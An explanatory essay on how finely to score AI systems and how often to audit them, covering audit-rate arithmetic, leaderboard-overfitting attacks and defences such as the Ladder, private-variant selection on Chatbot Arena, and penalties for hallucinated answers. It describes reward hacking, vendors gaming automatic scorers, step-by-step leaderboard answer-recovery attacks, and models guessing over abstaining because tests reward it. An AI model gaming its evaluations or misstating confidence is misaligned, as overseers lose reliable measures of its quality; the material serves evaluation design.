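# How Finely to Score AI Systems and How Often to Audit Them

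## The evaluator's three choices: how fine the score, how many checks, and where

Evaluating an AI system means comparing what it produces, or what its makers report about it, with some standard of quality or safety. Developers do this before they release a model, buyers do it while their customers use the model, and some regulators require it. Few evaluators can examine every output carefully, so they have to decide how detailed a score should be, how many outputs to check closely, and which ones. Much of the theory behind these decisions comes from older work in medical statistics, educational testing and the economics of fraud.

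A shop might rent a customer-service model that writes 10,000 answers a day, and pay the vendor a bonus for each conversation that solves the customer's problem. If a supervisor needs three minutes to judge an answer properly, judging them all would take 500 hours a day. So the shop runs a cheap automatic scorer on every answer, and the supervisor reads a few hundred.

*Score resolution* is the number of distinct values the automatic score can take. A pass-or-fail score has two, school grades have perhaps five, and a continuous number has no fixed limit. A score is fine if it has many possible values and coarse if it has few. The shop may also set a *threshold*, the score at which an answer (or a whole system) moves from one category to the next.

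The supervisor's reading is an *audit*, which means checking an output, a test run or a reported figure with a more reliable and more expensive method than the routine one. The *audit rate* is the share of items audited, so reading 500 out of 10,000 answers is a rate of 5%. A *uniform audit* gives every answer the same chance of being read. A *targeted audit* is more likely to check answers that look riskier or matter more, such as those that promise a refund.

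The automatic scorer is a *weak check*, a cheap test that a bad answer can pass. The supervisor is a *strong check*, which costs more and is treated as reliable even though supervisors make mistakes too. A scorer that is itself a language model grading another model's outputs is an *AI judge*. Before signing the contract, the shop might try the model on a *holdout set*, test questions whose answers it keeps from the vendor. *Gaming* means raising a measured score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. It is usually called *reward hacking* when a model does it in training, earning reward from a flawed check without doing the task.

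An audit can estimate a failure rate, find failures to fix, or deter gaming, and which answers the supervisor should read depends on the purpose. For estimation, a random sample works well. If 5% of answers are bad, reading 500 at random will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true rate. To find bad answers, the supervisor should read the ones most likely to be bad, but the failure rate in that sample can't be used directly as an estimate of the overall rate. Deterring gaming requires checks the vendor can't predict and a consequence the vendor wants to avoid.

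### What a coarse score throws away

Suppose the answers' quality scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, and the shop wants to estimate their average. It could keep each full score or record only whether the score is above some cut. Recording only pass or fail keeps a share φ² / [F(1 − F)] of the information about the average, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut and F is the fraction of scores below it. If the cut is at the median, φ² is 1/(2π) and F is one half, so the share is 2/π, or about 64%. The shop can then estimate the average about as precisely from 1,000 pass/fail results as from 637 full scores.

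The median is the best place to cut, but few pass marks are set there, because a service that failed on half its answers would not last long. By the same formula, a cut one standard deviation from the average keeps 44% of the information, and a cut two standard deviations away keeps 13%. Using more categories recovers most of the lost information. Three well-placed groups keep about 81% and five keep about 92%. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications*, a survey of practice in medical research, also notes that statistical efficiency rises with the number of groups, and adds that for normally distributed data the central groups should be larger than the outer ones.

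Practical estimates are close to the theoretical ones. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey study, estimates that reducing a five-point scale to two values often requires 1.5 to 2 times the sample size. This practice is widespread in medicine. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials, two thirds of which had a yes/no outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average than the trials with numerical outcomes, but still had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. Some of the outcomes were yes/no by nature, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reducing outcomes to two values, but it suggests that researchers underestimate how many extra cases a coarse outcome requires.

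Needing a yes/no decision is a poor reason to collect only yes/no data. A commenter on that post pointed out that a track coach who must pick or drop a runner doesn't use a stopwatch that shows only "fast" and "slow". Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that grouping can help present data, notably in tables, but consider it unnecessary for the analysis. The shop can store the full score and apply its threshold afterwards.

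The 64% figure concerns an average. Suppose two models have the same average score, but the second model's scores are spread twice as widely. If the threshold for a bad answer lies two of the first model's standard deviations below the average, 2.3% of the first model's answers fall below it, compared with 15.9% of the second's. Counting failures would reveal this difference, which comparing averages would miss. Some failures also have no degrees worth recording, such as a refund sent to the wrong account.

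### When the extra digits are noise

The first calculation treated each score as exact. But if the last digit of a score changes from one run to the next regardless of the answer's quality, that digit carries no information about quality, and a finer scale that includes it is no more informative.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much AI judges' scores vary between identical runs. Two older OpenAI models scored pairs of answers to 29 tasks from 1 to 10, fifty times each. Run-to-run noise made up 44.7% of the variance in the scores. Its standard deviation was about 0.6 points, so a single score had a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 1.2 points. The study is small, and Yagubyan chose answers of similar, high quality, which inflates the share of variance due to noise because the answers differ little. The 1.2-point margin depends less on that choice.

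Now suppose a judge with proportionally the same noise scores out of 100, so that the noise in its scores has a standard deviation of 6 points and a variance of 36. Rounding to steps of size h adds about h²/12 to the variance. Rounding to whole points adds a negligible 0.08. Rounding to the nearest five adds about 2, or 6% of the existing variance, and rounding to the nearest ten adds about 8, or 23%. The shop could cut the scale from 101 values to 21 with almost no loss of precision, but cutting it to two would still lose a lot.

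Tests of the scales themselves support the same conclusion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared scales for grading dialogue and found that judges' scores separated better answers from worse modestly more reliably with five points than with three. Seven points brought no consistent further gain and sometimes reduced reliability. Noise also limits what readers can conclude from a fine score once it is published. Researchers repeated the AI judge's scoring ten times for *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, and found error bars about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models. They advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

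### The chance of meeting a rare failure

Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a serious error, such as an invented legal right, and these errors occur independently. The shop then produces about ten of them a day. The probability that a random answer has no serious error is 0.999, so the probability that 500 random answers have none is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The supervisor who reads 500 random answers therefore has a 39% chance of finding at least one. She would have to read about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

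The same arithmetic applies when an audit finds no serious failures. Medical researchers use the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: if an event does not occur in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. After 500 clean readings, the shop can put that upper limit at 0.6%, which would mean sixty serious failures a day. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 500 answers were in Spanish, the upper limit for Spanish speakers is 6%.

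All this assumes that the reader recognises every failure they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for samples above 30, says reviewers who see a claim of "no events" should ask how thorough the search for harm was. A supervisor who spots only half of the invented rights would need about 6,000 readings for the same 95% chance of catching one.

Choosing which answers to read can help more than reading more of them. Suppose a crude filter flags 1,000 answers a day, and these contain eight of the ten failures. Five hundred random readings among the flagged answers then have a 98% chance of finding at least one failure, against 39% without the filter. But if the supervisor reads only flagged answers, she will never see the two failures the filter missed, and her measured failure rate will be about 0.8%, eight times the true rate for the whole service. She can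 correct the estimate by also reading some unflagged answers and weighting the two groups by their size. There are formulas for dividing the readings between the groups.

### How much auditing deters a false claim

So far nobody has been trying to get round the checks. The vendor, however, has a reason to. Suppose that it can collect a bonus of $10 by marking an unsolved conversation as solved, and that the shop charges it $100 for every false claim an audit turns up. More generally, let a false claim gain g, let it cost L when an audit exposes it, and let p be the probability of an audit. On average the claim is worth g − pL to the vendor, so it does not pay if

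pL ≥ g.

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, the audit rate must be at least 10%. (At exactly 10% the vendor is indifferent, so a careful shop would go slightly higher.)

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) base their analysis on the same expression, with a separate audit probability for each kind of claim. They cite two real penalties. Chinese export-control fines run from five to ten times the illicit turnover. If that turnover is the whole gain, the inequality requires an audit rate between 10% and 20%. Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $4 toll and the full fee, checking about 4% of drivers would be enough.

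As Das and colleagues state, these low rates assume that an audit always recognises a false claim and that a penalty at least as large as the payment always follows. If the supervisor recognises only half of the false claims, the required rate in the shop doubles to 20%. If the shop also waives half of its penalties to keep on good terms with the vendor, the rate doubles again to 40%. The vendor must also believe the audit rate and care about the money. When the vendor's real loss is smaller than its gain, no amount of auditing is enough.

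Deterrence also depends on the chance that an audit will hit a given claim, because the vendor weighs that chance, whereas the other two aims depend almost entirely on the number of readings. An estimate from 500 random readings is about equally precise whether the shop handles 10,000 answers or a million, but 500 audits of a million claims give each claim only a one in 2,000 chance of being checked. Targeting audits can also weaken deterrence. If the supervisor never reads conversations about delivery times, p is zero there, and a vendor who notices can file its false claims under that heading.

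### Goodhart's law and ordinary error

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The share of conversations that end without a complaint may track good service while nothing depends on it. When the vendor's bonus depends on it, the vendor will adjust the model until the share rises, and one way to raise it is to make complaining difficult. This can happen without anyone intending fraud, as long as the vendor keeps the changes that raise the share and drops the rest.

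*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a theoretical version of this for AI agents. The agent in the model divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers, and responds at least partly to the evaluation. Wang and Huang prove that it puts too little effort into the qualities left out. For example, suppose accuracy and courtesy matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation's reward for courtesy leads the agent to weight it twice as heavily as accuracy. The best division of effort is half and half, but the agent spends 80% on courtesy and 20% on accuracy. The proof depends on its assumptions and does not establish how large the distortion is in any real system. It does imply that scoring courtesy more finely would not restore the effort lost from accuracy, because a finer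 score does not extend the evaluation to the qualities it leaves out.

Gaming and random error both make a score differ from the truth, but they need different remedies. Random error pushes scores up as often as down, and averaging four independent runs halves it, but no number of repeats reduces systematic error. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI judges score student essays. On a Portuguese-language exam scale from 0 to 1000, the harshest and the most lenient judge differed by 219 points on average. Repeating the calls made each judge's scores more stable but not more accurate. Nobody was gaming these judges, but gaming is also a systematic error. The evaluated party produces it, so it favours that party and can grow as the party learns what the check rewards.

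In the shop, running the automatic scorer twice on the same answers would reveal its random error. Comparing its scores with the supervisor's on a random sample would reveal systematic error. If the gap between the two sets of scores widens in the months after the bonus starts, gaming is a likely explanation. But customers may also have started asking questions that the scorer handles badly, and the supervisor would have to read the answers to find out.

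## Public leaderboards: how precisely and how often to report a score

The shop keeps the answers to its holdout set from the vendor, but if it reports the score after every attempt, each score reveals some information about them. Organisers of machine-learning competitions face the same problem with hundreds of entrants. On Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, entrants submit predicted answers for a set of test cases, and a public leaderboard ranks them by their best score so far. Kaggle computes that score from one part of the test set and awards prizes based on scores on the rest, so an inflated public score need not decide the winner. Leaderboards for language models often have only the public ranking.

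### How scores give away the hidden answers

Suppose the public score is the share of 4,000 yes/no questions that an entrant answers correctly. The entrant submits a list of answers, changes one of them and submits again. The score rises by 1/4,000 if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the entrant can recover the whole answer key in about 4,000 submissions, without building a model or cheating inside a test run.

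In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed a faster attack that starts from random lists of answers. A random list gets 2,000 of the 4,000 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, or 0.8 percentage points. One list might score 50.9% and another 49.4%. These differences are luck, but the leaderboard reports them, so the entrant learns which lists were lucky. A list that scores 49.4% is useful too, because reversing every answer in it gives one that scores 50.6%.

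Suppose the entrant submits 400 random lists and reverses every one that scored under half. The lists now average about 50.6%. The entrant then combines them by majority vote, question by question. On a typical question about 202.5 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. The leaderboard therefore shows about 60% for a method that would score 50% on any new question. In general the displayed accuracy is about

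Φ(√(2k/πn)),

where k is the number of submissions, n is the number of labels and Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x.

Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the lists that score under half, which leaves about 200 votes and a displayed score of about 57%. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) introduced reversing those lists instead. Its attack on 1,000 labels reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% the formula gives.

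Limiting submissions also weakens the attack. With 100 submissions instead of 400, the attack on 4,000 labels reaches 55%. Rounding the scores does not prevent the false gain. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt prove that the gain still grows in proportion to √(k/n) even with much coarser steps of 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. At that resolution, the luckiest lists still get visibly higher scores than the rest.

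Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks doesn't solve the problem either. Zheng describes an entrant with two accounts who uses one to submit a random list of answers and the other to submit the same list with one answer changed. The ranks show which list is better. The entrant then changes another answer, submits the new list from the account that is behind, and checks whether that account moves ahead. Repeating this step leads to a perfect score.

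### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how often an entrant learns anything new. The organiser chooses a margin, say one percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's score on the holdout set, without showing it.
2. Compare it with the score now displayed for that entrant.
3. If it is higher by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and display it.
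4. Otherwise, display the old score again.

Zheng simplified the procedure. Since the displayed score is always rounded, a separate margin is redundant, and the organiser can just show the entrant's best score so far, rounded. The display then changes only when a new score is at least half a step above it. Rounding is enough here only because the leaderboard shows the best score so far. The majority-vote attack defeats leaderboards that show a rounded score for every submission.

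| Submission | Score on the holdout set | Ladder displays | Simplified version displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 61.8% | 61% | 62% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 61% | 62% |
| 4 | 62.7% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 63% | 63% |

With steps of one point, the displayed score can rise at most a hundred times, however many submissions arrive, and most replies only repeat the old score. An entrant's next submission can depend on the answer key only through these replies, which limits the possible sequences of submissions. Blum and Hardt count these sequences and apply a standard bound on sampling error to all of them at once.

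They define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the entrant's best submission so far. With a suitable margin, this error is with high probability at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The Ladder's error bound depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm, whereas under Kaggle's method the error can grow with √k. No method can guarantee an error below a constant times √(log(k)/n), where n is the number of test examples. That limit is lower than the Ladder's bound, so a better method may exist.

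Zheng estimates that the Ladder's guarantee requires about a million labels to limit the error to one percentage point, ignoring constants and the logarithm. With 400 submissions and the constants in his inequality restored, the guarantee provides no information unless there are more than ten million labels. He also reports finding no attack as damaging as the bound allows, so the Ladder may do better in practice than the theory implies.

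Blum and Hardt tested a version of the leaderboard that sets its own margin. It updates the displayed score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. They attacked it with lists of random guesses at 4,000 labels, adapting the attack to combine only the lists that had raised the displayed score. The final score stayed within the range that luck alone would produce for the best of that many random lists, which is about 52% for 400 lists. Kaggle's method showed a much larger false gain on the same 4,000 labels, though the combined list still scored only about 50% on 8,000 other labels.

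They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed order on the public one, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The replay shows that using the Ladder would have done little harm to the rankings in that competition. Because little overfitting had occurred there, the replay isn't evidence that the Ladder protects against ordinary, non-malicious overfitting.

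Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. Its guarantee applies to each account, so an entrant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng also broke the self-adjusting version by starting with a list of half ones and half zeros and swapping one pair at a time. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes another attack that works when the test set is small, as it often is in medicine. The attacker submits many one-variable models, keeps the variable that caused the last rise in the displayed score, tries adding each of the others, and repeats.

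In a simulation with 120 cases, about a third of them used for the leaderboard score, ten rounds of the attack brought the displayed error down to about 0.4, compared with about 1 for always guessing the average. None of the 1,000 variables had any real connection with the outcome. The attack needs unlimited submissions. Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose adding randomness to the displayed score by averaging it over random resamples of the test data, which makes it harder to trace a small change to one variable.

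### What the entrant loses

The Ladder gives honest entrants less feedback. In the table, it displays 61% after the third submission, although that submission was almost three points worse than the first. A team with a bug in its latest version would learn only that it had not improved. A team making many small improvements sees no change in its displayed score until the improvements together exceed the margin, and then can't tell which of them helped.

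Rounding scores to whole points matters little to an entrant estimating the accuracy of one system, because it adds only about 14% to the variance of a score near 60% on 4,000 labels. It matters more when comparing two versions of the same system. Both answer the same questions and usually make the same mistakes, so the difference between their scores varies less than either score does. Suppose they differ on 100 of the 4,000 answers, and the new version is right on 60 of these and the old one on 40. The gain is half a point, about twice its standard error, so a direct comparison would probably detect it, but scores rounded to whole points could easily hide it.

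### Keeping the tasks private

The Ladder protects a fixed answer key, but a developer can also exploit a leaderboard without learning any answers, by putting too little effort into whatever the leaderboard doesn't test, like the agent in Wang and Huang's model. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, treats this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society but has test tasks for only some of them. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score, and the developer then decides what to train for.

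Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed list of tasks an evaluator publishes, there are conditions under which the model that is best for the developer is worse for society than another available model. The proof works by adding an unlisted task that matters a great deal. It shows that a fixed list can fail, but not how badly current lists fail.

Suppose that coding, mathematics, law and medicine matter equally, but the evaluator has tasks only for coding and mathematics. If the evaluator publishes its tasks, the developer trains for those two subjects. If it keeps the tasks private and draws one at random, the developer has to guess which subjects they cover. A developer who thinks all four are equally likely will train for all four. Secrecy broadens the developer's effort here because the developer overestimates how many subjects the evaluator can test.

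The result therefore depends on the developer knowing about the missing tasks and believing they might come up. A developer who correctly guesses that the collection holds only coding and mathematics will behave as if the list were public. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance, where B is the most that any task's score can vary between models. The distance is the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Since the loss can't exceed B anyway, this bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are not always measurable or consistent.

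One random task also makes a very noisy score. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of σ, averaging k tasks gives a variance of about σ²/k, provided k is small compared with the evaluator's collection. But if the evaluator reveals the tasks it used after each round, the developer has seen about kt of them after t rounds and can infer what the collection covers. For a developer who knows every task and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance, the bound on the loss becomes

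4B × kt/(kt + N),

where N is the number of tasks that exist. The bound reaches B, and stops being informative, once kt exceeds a third of N. Take 400 tasks and a σ of 20 points. With one task a round the score has a standard error of 20 points, but the guarantee lasts for 133 rounds. With 16 tasks a round the standard error falls to 5 points and the guarantee lasts for 8 rounds.

The evaluator can offset the leak by finding gaps in its collection, for example from users' reports of failures, and adding tasks to fill them. The faster it does so, the more tasks it can justify revealing. When corrections are fast, the paper's rule of thumb for the best number of tasks per round is roughly σ√(ρN), where scores run from 0 to 1 and ρ is the share of the collection's weight that the evaluator shifts to newly found gaps each round. The rule gives equal weight to the variance of the score and the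 loss from narrow training, but an evaluator might reasonably weight them differently.

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues fitted a statistical model with eight underlying skills to the results of 48 AI models on the 13,542 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They built a pool of 400 tasks and gave a simulated evaluator access to four of the skills, which left it with 90 tasks. A simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills. When the evaluator published its tasks, the result stayed well below the best possible, however many it published. With random private tasks, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the best result, while one that knew about fewer skills gained less. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the loss kept growing, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With corrections,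 it rose at first and then fell.

The questions and model results were real, but no developer trained anything, so the experiment checks the mathematics under its own assumptions and doesn't show how real companies respond to secrecy. The slow rate of correction is also a practical obstacle. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to examine. Some leaderboards have nevertheless moved toward private tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a combined index of model performance, added a benchmark with a private test set and gave more weight to held-out questions, explicitly to prevent gaming.

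### Publishing the best of many private entries

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, so it has no answer key that could leak. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in games and sports. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

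A developer can still benefit from repeated scores if it can choose which one to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons. They reported that a few companies had tested many private model variants and published only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The abstract of the conference version doesn't name Meta and says that the provider with 27 variants then published one model, which took second place.

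Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical entries would therefore score, on average, about 20 points above their true level. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

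The site's operator, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It pointed out that the two identical models' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. Arena's objection to the simulations was stronger. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink as new votes arrived.

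If luck has raised a model's score by 20 points after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 independent votes should reduce the excess to about 10 points, and by 30,000 votes in total it should be about 2. Fresh votes don't remove the gain from tuning a model to please Arena's voters. Arena thinks a good benchmark should help developers find the model people prefer. Singh and colleagues worry that success on Arena might not carry over to other uses.

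Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version Meta released publicly did significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

Private testing also gives developers more of the users' prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's and OpenAI's models had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI judge and so isn't evidence about ratings from human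 votes. The experiment still shows how much a model can gain on one kind of question without a similar gain elsewhere. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena's operator now earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers (LMArena, 2026).

Some of the rules have since changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 30, 2026, lets every developer test several private variants, capacity permitting. If a developer releases a model after a private test, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Arena also publishes a list of models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues found 205 that had disappeared without notice. But it still shares private test results only with the developer. It hasn't adopted Singh and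 colleagues' proposals to publish every private score permanently and to set a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time.

Even without selection, exact ranks can be more precise than the votes support. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first by removing two of 57,477 votes. They searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never have this effect. Still, the result shows that the leader's advantage was tiny, which is another reason to read such rankings as broad tiers.

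### When coarse grades draw more effort

Coarse scores can also change how hard competitors work. In *Grading Exams* (2010), the economists Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos showed that when students care about their rank in the class, broad grades can often motivate them better than exact marks.

Suppose a strong and a weak developer compete on a leaderboard. The strong one scores between 80 and 90 if it works hard and between 70 and 80 if it coasts. The weak one scores between 50 and 60 if it works hard and between 40 and 50 if it coasts. All scores within a range are equally likely. A developer's payoff is 1 for finishing above its rival, 0 for a tie and −1 for finishing below, minus 0.3 if it works hard. If the leaderboard shows exact scores, the strong developer finishes first whatever either of them does, so both coast.

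Now suppose the leaderboard shows only an A for 85 or more, a B for 50 to 85 and a C below 50. Working hard gets the weak developer a B instead of a C. If the strong developer also works hard, it gets an A half the time and a B the other half, so the weak developer's effort turns a certain defeat into an even chance of a tie. That is worth 0.5, more than the 0.3 it gives up by working hard. If the strong developer doesn't work hard, the weak one's effort guarantees a tie, which is worth even more. The weak developer will therefore work hard, so the strong one can finish ahead only by getting an A. Working hard gives it an even chance of an A, which is also worth 0.5, so it works hard too.

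The thresholds have to be in the right places. If the A began at 80, the strong developer could guarantee itself an A by working hard. The weak developer would then have no reason to try, and without a challenger the strong one could stop working hard again. Dubey and Geanakoplos likewise conclude that when abilities differ widely, the best scheme awards fewer top grades than there are top students.

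The example also assumes that the competitors care only about rank and that what they gain is worth the effort. If buyers could see the exact scores and paid more for a 90 than for an 80, the strong developer would have a reason to work anyway. If the two developers were evenly matched, exact scores would already reward a little extra effort, and broad grades might remove that reward by producing ties.

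*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2026) studies a rater with a different motive, which is to raise average quality. Buyers pay for the quality they infer from the rating. In a simplified version, a developer of ability a spends q²/(2a) to reach quality q. If the rater publishes exact quality, the developer's best choice is q = a, so developers with abilities 1 and 0.4 produce qualities 1 and 0.4. Under a pass/fail rating, buyers expect a developer that fails to have quality 0 and pay it nothing, so a developer will go up to nearly 2a in order to pass. A pass mark just under 2 gets the stronger developer to produce almost twice as much quality as it would under exact scores, but the weaker one produces nothing.

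With one developer of each kind, total quality is 1.4 under exact publication and almost 2 under the high pass mark. With one strong developer and three weak ones, exact publication gives 2.2 and the high pass mark still gives almost 2. The rater would do better by setting a minimum standard just under 0.8 and publishing exact quality above it. All three weak developers would then meet the standard and the strong one would still produce quality of 1, for a total of almost 3.4.

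Xiao proves the general versions. A pass/fail rating is among the best possible schemes if higher ability is always at least as common as lower ability. If ability follows a bell curve or a similarly shaped distribution, the best scheme sets a minimum standard and publishes exact quality above it. If middling ability is scarce compared with high and low ability, some randomness can help. For example, every product that meets the standard could get a seal, but only some would have a detailed assessment published.

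These results assume that a developer can choose its model's quality exactly and that the rating depends on that quality. If a developer can raise its score by tuning a model to the leaderboard's voters, a demanding pass mark also increases the reward for such tuning.

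## Marking test attempts: wrong answers, abstentions and cheating

A leaderboard may show a score of 61.2%, but the evaluator usually marks each attempt only as a pass or a fail, and the score is the share of passes. Some attempts fit neither category well, such as when a model says it doesn't know the answer or passes by finding a way around the task. How the evaluator marks these attempts can change the score by far more than its last digit, and can reverse the order of two models.

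### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever its guess has some chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this marking helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. The errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text and can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Later training could teach it to abstain on questions about such facts. But developers choose their data, methods and model versions partly by test scores, so they tend to keep whatever makes a model guess.

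Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge score answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that, even on this finer scale, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods.

Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show this effect. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

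### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its guess is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3.)

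| Chance that the guess is right | Average points, right-or-wrong marking | Average points, wrong answers cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | −2.6 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 |

The evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Both schemes have three categories instead of two, but the third matters only if models abstain. For models that answer every question, the penalised score is four times the accuracy minus three, so it ranks them exactly as accuracy does.

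Several Indian entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. Without that information, a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty. Stating it also lets the evaluator ask the same questions with different penalties and check that the model abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt the change, because developers pay less attention to separate tests of hallucination.

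In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (the *Nature* version), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how marking affects a developer's choices. They gave four models SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and tried to reduce false answers by having each model answer twice, check whether its answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't.

This step lowered the share of questions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly from 71% to 61%, but it also cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the step. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, however, the step raises the score from 0.43 to 0.52. With a penalty of three points, it would raise the score from about −0.13 to 0.34. The step also lowered accuracy and raised the score with a one-point penalty for the other three models.

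When the questions stated how answers would be marked, the step improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, Kalai and colleagues had changed the step so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. The gain of one or two percentage points there came from having a second try. The results at higher penalties show more about caution. Without the step, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had abstained every time, even though the questions stated the penalty.

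That comparison also shows a weakness of the penalised score. A model that never answers scores zero, which beats all four models, but few buyers would pay for it. A shop choosing a customer-service model would want to see the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions so it could apply a penalty that fits its own business.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other objections. People rarely tell a model how confident it should be before answering, so a test that leaves the penalty unstated is closer to ordinary use. No single penalty suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Marking with three categories still groups small slips with dangerous falsehoods, and it has no obvious place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

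OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that more accurate models won't make the issue disappear. It says accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions are unanswerable, but a model can still abstain on them. A model with a search engine still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing.

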